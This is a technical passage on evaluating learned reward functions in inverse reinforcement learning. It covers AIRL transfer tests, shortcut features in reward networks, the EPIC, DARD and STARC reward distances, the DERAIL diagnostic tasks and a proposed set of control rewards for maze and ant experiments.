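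Giving every episode the same length prevents a learner from using length as a clue to the reward. By default, the imitation library stops with an error if it finds episodes of different lengths, according to its *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* page. The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes versions of standard robot tasks that remove such clues and add to the observation whatever a learner needs to compute the reward.

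### Inputs that already contain the answer

A reward network can't recover a quantity it can't observe, so adding the missing information makes a test fairer. But if the rewarded quantity appears in the observation as a single number, the learner only has to give that number a positive weight.

The 2017 ant may be such a case. The standard ant's observation includes the torso's forward velocity, which is also the main term in its true reward. AIRL's reward term g was linear, so with that input it could represent forward speed exactly using one weight. Fu and colleagues don't list the inputs of their modified ant, so checking whether velocity was included would require the environment's code. If it was, the result shows that AIRL found a useful weight for one input, and is much weaker evidence that AIRL could learn a goal that no single input measures.

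A linear reward was not enough by itself, though. The appendix gives the same linear form for AIRL in general, but the version that also took actions as input failed on the disabled ant.

If the maze reward is a linear function of only the point mass's coordinates, it has no peak at the goal and keeps rising in one direction. An agent trained on it could still stop at the goal if the goal lies against the outer wall on the side where the reward is highest. Fu and colleagues don't list the maze's inputs either, so this explanation is also unconfirmed. A tester could check by moving the outer wall back and seeing whether the agent overshoots the goal.

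The tester can also measure how easy the inputs make the task by fitting a linear regression from them to the true reward. If the fit is nearly perfect, the test is worth repeating with a neural network as the reward, or without the decisive input. If that input is removed, there must be another way to infer it, such as two successive positions in place of a speed.

### Wrong rewards that lead to the right actions

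In the three-state example, a wrong reward and the true one had the same best action after some changes. Gleave and colleagues give a similar case on a 3 × 3 grid. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves where it intends, two rewards called Path and Cliff both send it along the middle row, so watching trained agents there cannot distinguish the two rewards. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row instead, where the penalty is 1, to avoid slipping into a penalty of 4.

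Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found this kind of lucky reward in trained networks. In their first environment, an agent on an 11 × 11 grid earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appears at random in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict the reward from images of the grid before and after each move. They calculated how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel and found that it depended almost entirely on the image after the move.

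This was surprising because the simulator uses the first image to find the goal and the second to check whether the agent covers it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule that outputs 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This rule gives the right answer in the original environment because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

They tested the guess with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the network's output was close to 1. With two goals, it was close to 0 even when the agent had just reached one of them, and with many goals it was strongly negative.

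They then trained new agents in an environment with a goal in both corners. The network's outputs were now wrong, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. But the output was still higher on a goal, and the agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment where the learned reward would fail, though they did not test it. If touching some object removed all the goals, the agent would go straight to that object and never earn any true reward.

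They also fitted rewards to two Atari games. In Seaquest, the network's output depended mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, it depended mainly on the ball. The table gives the true return of agents trained with and without the score on screen. They learned both rewards from images that included the score.

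| Game | Score on screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | No | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Removing the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but the return of agents trained on it rose from 41 to 58 per cent of that of agents trained on the true reward. That rise may be due to chance, since there is no measure of spread. But the reward could still train a useful policy without its main source of information, so a high return after a change doesn't show that the reward relied on the right features.

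These networks learned directly from the true reward, which should be easier than learning from demonstrations, so rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning could well contain similar shortcuts. However, Michaud and colleagues mostly changed what the agent saw rather than what its actions did. They conclude that measuring a network's sensitivity to its inputs can't predict whether a reward will transfer. The handmade images were more informative because they showed which rule the network followed.

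### Comparing the rewards directly

In a benchmark, the tester has the true reward and can compare it with the learned one directly. If both rewards depend only on the state and should differ only by a constant, the tester only needs to subtract each reward's average and compare the results state by state, as Fu and colleagues did for their random 16-state processes. Unlike a return, this comparison also shows where an error is. The tester should list separately any states that no agent can reach in the source environment. As Villin and colleagues note, demonstrations contain no information about the reward in those states, but a change in dynamics may make them reachable.

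Rewards that take the next state as input can also differ by shaping, so a comparison has to remove it first. Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), does this by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random and independently, and E is the average over them. The calculation has three steps:

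1. For each sampled transition from s to s′, subtract the average reward for leaving s and add γ times the average reward for leaving s′. If shaping raises the potential of s by 10, R(s, a, s′) and the average for leaving s both fall by 10, so the subtraction cancels the change. The same happens for s′.
2. Subtract the last term, which is the same for every transition and removes any remaining constant.
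3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect match, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites.

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward does not change its distance from another reward. Two different rewards can therefore have a distance of zero, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this is desirable when the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

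EPIC assumes nothing about the dynamics, so it pairs every state with every other, including pairs that no action could connect. This suits a transfer test in principle, because a new environment might allow those transitions. But a neural network's reward for an impossible transition, such as a robot crossing a room in one step, is arbitrary.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* proposes DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to avoid this. It uses nearly the same formula but draws next states from a model of the dynamics:

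C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping cancels as before, and nearly all the transitions are realistic. The exception is the last term, where the agent might need slightly more than one step to get from S′ to S″ because S″ follows s′ rather than S′. DARD then uses the same correlation as EPIC.

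DARD assumes that the dynamics stay about the same. The DARD paper includes a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. DARD gives this reward a distance of zero from the true reward, but it could fail in a target environment where some of the impossible transitions become possible. A tester who uses DARD for transfer should therefore run it with the target's dynamics.

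*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances that also depend on the dynamics. One version works as follows:

1. Choose a policy and calculate V(s), the return it would collect from each state under the reward in question.
2. Replace the reward for each state and action with the average of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s) over the possible next states S′. Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so it cancels. Averaging also removes S′-redistribution.
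3. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter, and measure how far apart the two results are.

A distance of zero then means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order under the chosen dynamics. The second step turns a reward into the chosen policy's advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than that policy's usual behaviour. The choice of dynamics matters in a transfer test because the source expert's advantage function has a distance of zero from the true reward under the source dynamics, yet it can fail badly after the change. Measuring the distance under the target dynamics would reveal the difference.

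### A maze experiment with a misleading reward

Gleave and colleagues checked whether EPIC predicts returns in the 2017 maze. They calculated distances from the true reward using only transitions from the source maze, which came from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture that switched between the two. They then trained nine policies on each reward in the source maze and nine in the target, where the wall had moved.

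Two of the learned rewards came from networks trained on the true reward or on preferences between short trajectories. Two more came from AIRL. The last reward, Mirage, was designed to mislead. It matched the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where its value was higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, source | Return, target |
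|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state–action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones under every coverage distribution. However, it failed to identify Mirage as a bad reward when the transitions came from only the random policy or only the expert, because neither went near the trap often enough. EPIC identified Mirage as bad when the transitions came from a mixture of the two, because the expert's actions took the agent around the wall and the random actions then took it near the trap.

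Training a policy on Mirage revealed the reward's error even in the source maze, so Mirage was not a lucky reward in the usual sense. This ordinary test detected the error better than a reward distance computed with poor coverage.

Each of the six rewards did well in both mazes or badly in both, so none was lucky. The experiment therefore shows that EPIC can predict whether a reward will train a good policy, but it doesn't test whether EPIC can pick out a reward that works in the source and fails in the target.

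The AIRL results also complicate the 2017 findings. The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards did well in the source maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained there from scratch on the same rewards failed. The low scores in the target may therefore have nothing to do with the moved wall. The state-only reward was 16 points below the oracle in the target, whereas Fu and colleagues reported a gap of 0.37. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this difference, because Gleave and colleagues used the best of five AIRL runs. Their reward was a neural network with two hidden layers, whereas Fu and colleagues describe a linear one. That may explain some of the difference, but the code and the reinforcement-learning algorithm differed too.

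### When a small distance misleads

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true return a policy can lose, even under new dynamics. Writing D for the distance, they show that the loss is at most

16K × (size of the true reward) × D / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the best policies would make. If those policies often make a transition that the coverage distribution almost never includes, K is so large that the guarantee is useless. Mirage relies on this gap. Even with uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.99, the multiplier on the distance is then up to 3.2 million, so the distance would have to be tiny to guarantee anything.

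*STARC* proves that distances built like EPIC also can't limit the loss as a share of the best possible return. For example, two rewards could be exact opposites on every possible transition, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Adding the same enormous numbers to both on impossible transitions makes those numbers dominate the correlation, so the distance shrinks towards zero while the policies remain opposites. EPIC's own guarantee still holds because the size of the reward has grown as well. The example is artificial, since few true rewards would assign huge values to impossible events.

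In practice, unreliable network outputs are a more common problem. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* compared a reward fitted to a shaped version of the true one with a reward learned from preferences. Using transitions from random actions, EPIC measured their distances from the true reward as 0.182 and 0.165, so the second looked slightly better. But policies trained on the first earned 82.3 on average, compared with 32.8 for the second. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, though the difference was too small to indicate how much worse the second was.

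DARD failed in the point-mass maze. It measured the distance between the true reward and a reward fitted to it as 0.195 with random actions and 0.480 with the expert's, while EPIC measured 0.015 and 0.034. The point mass moves so little in one step that all the transitions from a given state have almost the same reward, so when DARD subtracts the local average, mostly the network's noise remains. When the researchers made each step five times longer, DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

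EPIC is the better choice for the maze because the learned rewards there mostly ignored the next state, so impossible transitions did little harm. The same reasoning applies to any state-only reward, including AIRL's g, as long as the sampled states resemble the training data. For a reward on the ant that takes the next state as input, a tester could try DARD with the target simulator, but should first check that different actions lead to noticeably different rewards.

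A learned reward at an EPIC distance of zero from the true reward can still produce a poor policy, because the distance doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from. For example, a reward given only at the maze exit is at distance zero from a shaped version that is much easier to learn from. A reward at a large distance can still produce a good policy if the difference doesn't affect behavior in the chosen target environment.

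Distances are at least quick to compute. For 25 comparisons on a simple task, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training the policies would have taken about four hours. A tester can calculate distances for every saved reward and compare them with the returns. A reward with a good return but a large distance may be lucky and is worth testing in another target.

### Diagnostic tasks

DERAIL contains other small tasks besides the two on episode length. Each checks for one fault, much as a unit test checks one part of a program. These three are the most relevant to reward transfer:

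| Task | Set-up | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A safe route reaches the goal in two steps. A shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. | Whether the method accounts for chance in the dynamics |
| NoisyObs | The agent must reach the centre of a grid. Its observation has two coordinates and 20 random numbers. | Whether the method ignores irrelevant inputs |
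| InitShift | The expert starts at the root of a branching path. The learner starts on a branch the expert never takes. | What the method does where the demonstrations contain no information |

In InitShift, the learner can reach only two end points, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about which is better. A method that learns only from demonstrations can therefore pick the right one only by luck or because the test leaked information.

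Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds and again found large differences between implementations. On a curve-tracing task, one implementation of AIRL nearly matched the expert and another did worse than random. Running these tasks before a transfer test could keep a researcher from attributing the effects of a bug to a change in the environment, such as a moved wall.

DERAIL scores the policy that each algorithm learns and doesn't change the dynamics, so it doesn't replace the transfer test. Its InitShift task is the closest to a transfer test, but it changes only the starting state. A tester can extend the other tasks by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it.

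### Control rewards for a maze or ant test

The evidence suggests using five control rewards whose results the tester can predict. The tester trains new policies on each one in both the source and the target, with the same algorithm, number of steps and discount factor as for the learned reward. All episodes should have the same length. The table gives the expected results.

| Reward | In the source | In the target |
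|---|---|---|
| True reward | Close to the expert | Well above random and policy transfer |
| True reward with next-state shaping | Matches the true reward | Matches the true reward |
| Source policy's advantage function | Close to the expert | Well below the true reward |
| Constant reward | Like a random policy | Like a random policy |
| Untrained network | Well below the true reward | Well below the true reward |

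An agent trained on the **true reward** serves as the oracle. If it fails in both environments, the likely cause is the algorithm or the training budget. If it fails only in the target, the change in dynamics is probably too severe. The imitation library has a setting for this kind of check that replaces the learned reward with the true one during training.

For the **true reward with next-state shaping**, the tester adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward, where s′ is the state the agent reaches and Φ is the same potential as in the planted reward. If the score falls well below the oracle's, the shaping has made learning harder or hasn't fully cancelled. The tester should check that the discount factors match and that the episodes are long enough. With γ = 0.99, 37 per cent of the final state's potential remains after 100 steps, but almost none after 1,000. Until this control works, the tester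 can't assume that a low-scoring learned reward is wrong, since harmless shaping could also lower the score.

The **source policy's advantage function** is that planted reward. It differs from the previous control only in taking the next state from the source simulator instead of the target simulator. If the shaped reward works in the target and the advantage function doesn't, the source dynamics must be responsible. If both work, the tester needs a different wall position or a more disruptive injury. If the advantage function fails in the source as well, the estimate of Φ may be poor. Fixed-length episodes are especially important here because an optimal policy's advantage is never positive, so an untrained agent could avoid penalties by ending the episode.

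The state–action version of AIRL played roughly this role in 2017. It failed in both target environments, which suggests that those environments could expose rewards tied to the old dynamics. But Fu and colleagues don't report retraining on its reward in the source environment, and in Gleave and colleagues' experiment the state–action reward failed in the source too.

A constant reward contains no information about the task. If an agent trained on it scores clearly above a random policy, the agent is learning from something else, most likely a rule that ends episodes early. If the tester has to keep such a rule, the tester can train one agent with a reward of +1 at every step and another with −1. The better score shows how well an agent can do just by staying alive or finishing quickly, and an agent trained on the learned reward has to beat it.

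An **untrained network** has the same inputs, structure and output formula as the learned reward, but random weights. The tester should draw at least ten and look at each score, because an average could hide a few high ones. If the reward is linear and its inputs include the ant's forward speed, about half of the random networks will give speed a positive weight. Some of those may train the ant to walk forward, and some with a negative weight may train it to walk backward. If several networks score close to the oracle, the inputs and form of the reward account for much of the score. A high score for a single learned reward is then weak evidence that the method learned anything from the expert.

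With five policies per control in each environment, and one for each of ten untrained networks, the whole set takes 60 training runs. Gleave and colleagues needed about 16 minutes per policy on a very simple task. At that rate, all 60 runs would take about 16 hours, though training on the ant would take longer.

None of the five controls is a wrong state-only reward, so the tester should add one. In the maze, it could be a copy of Mirage with its trap placed where it is easy to reach only after the wall moves. On the ant, it could be a reward for speed in any direction, which a healthy ant trained to run forward would also satisfy.
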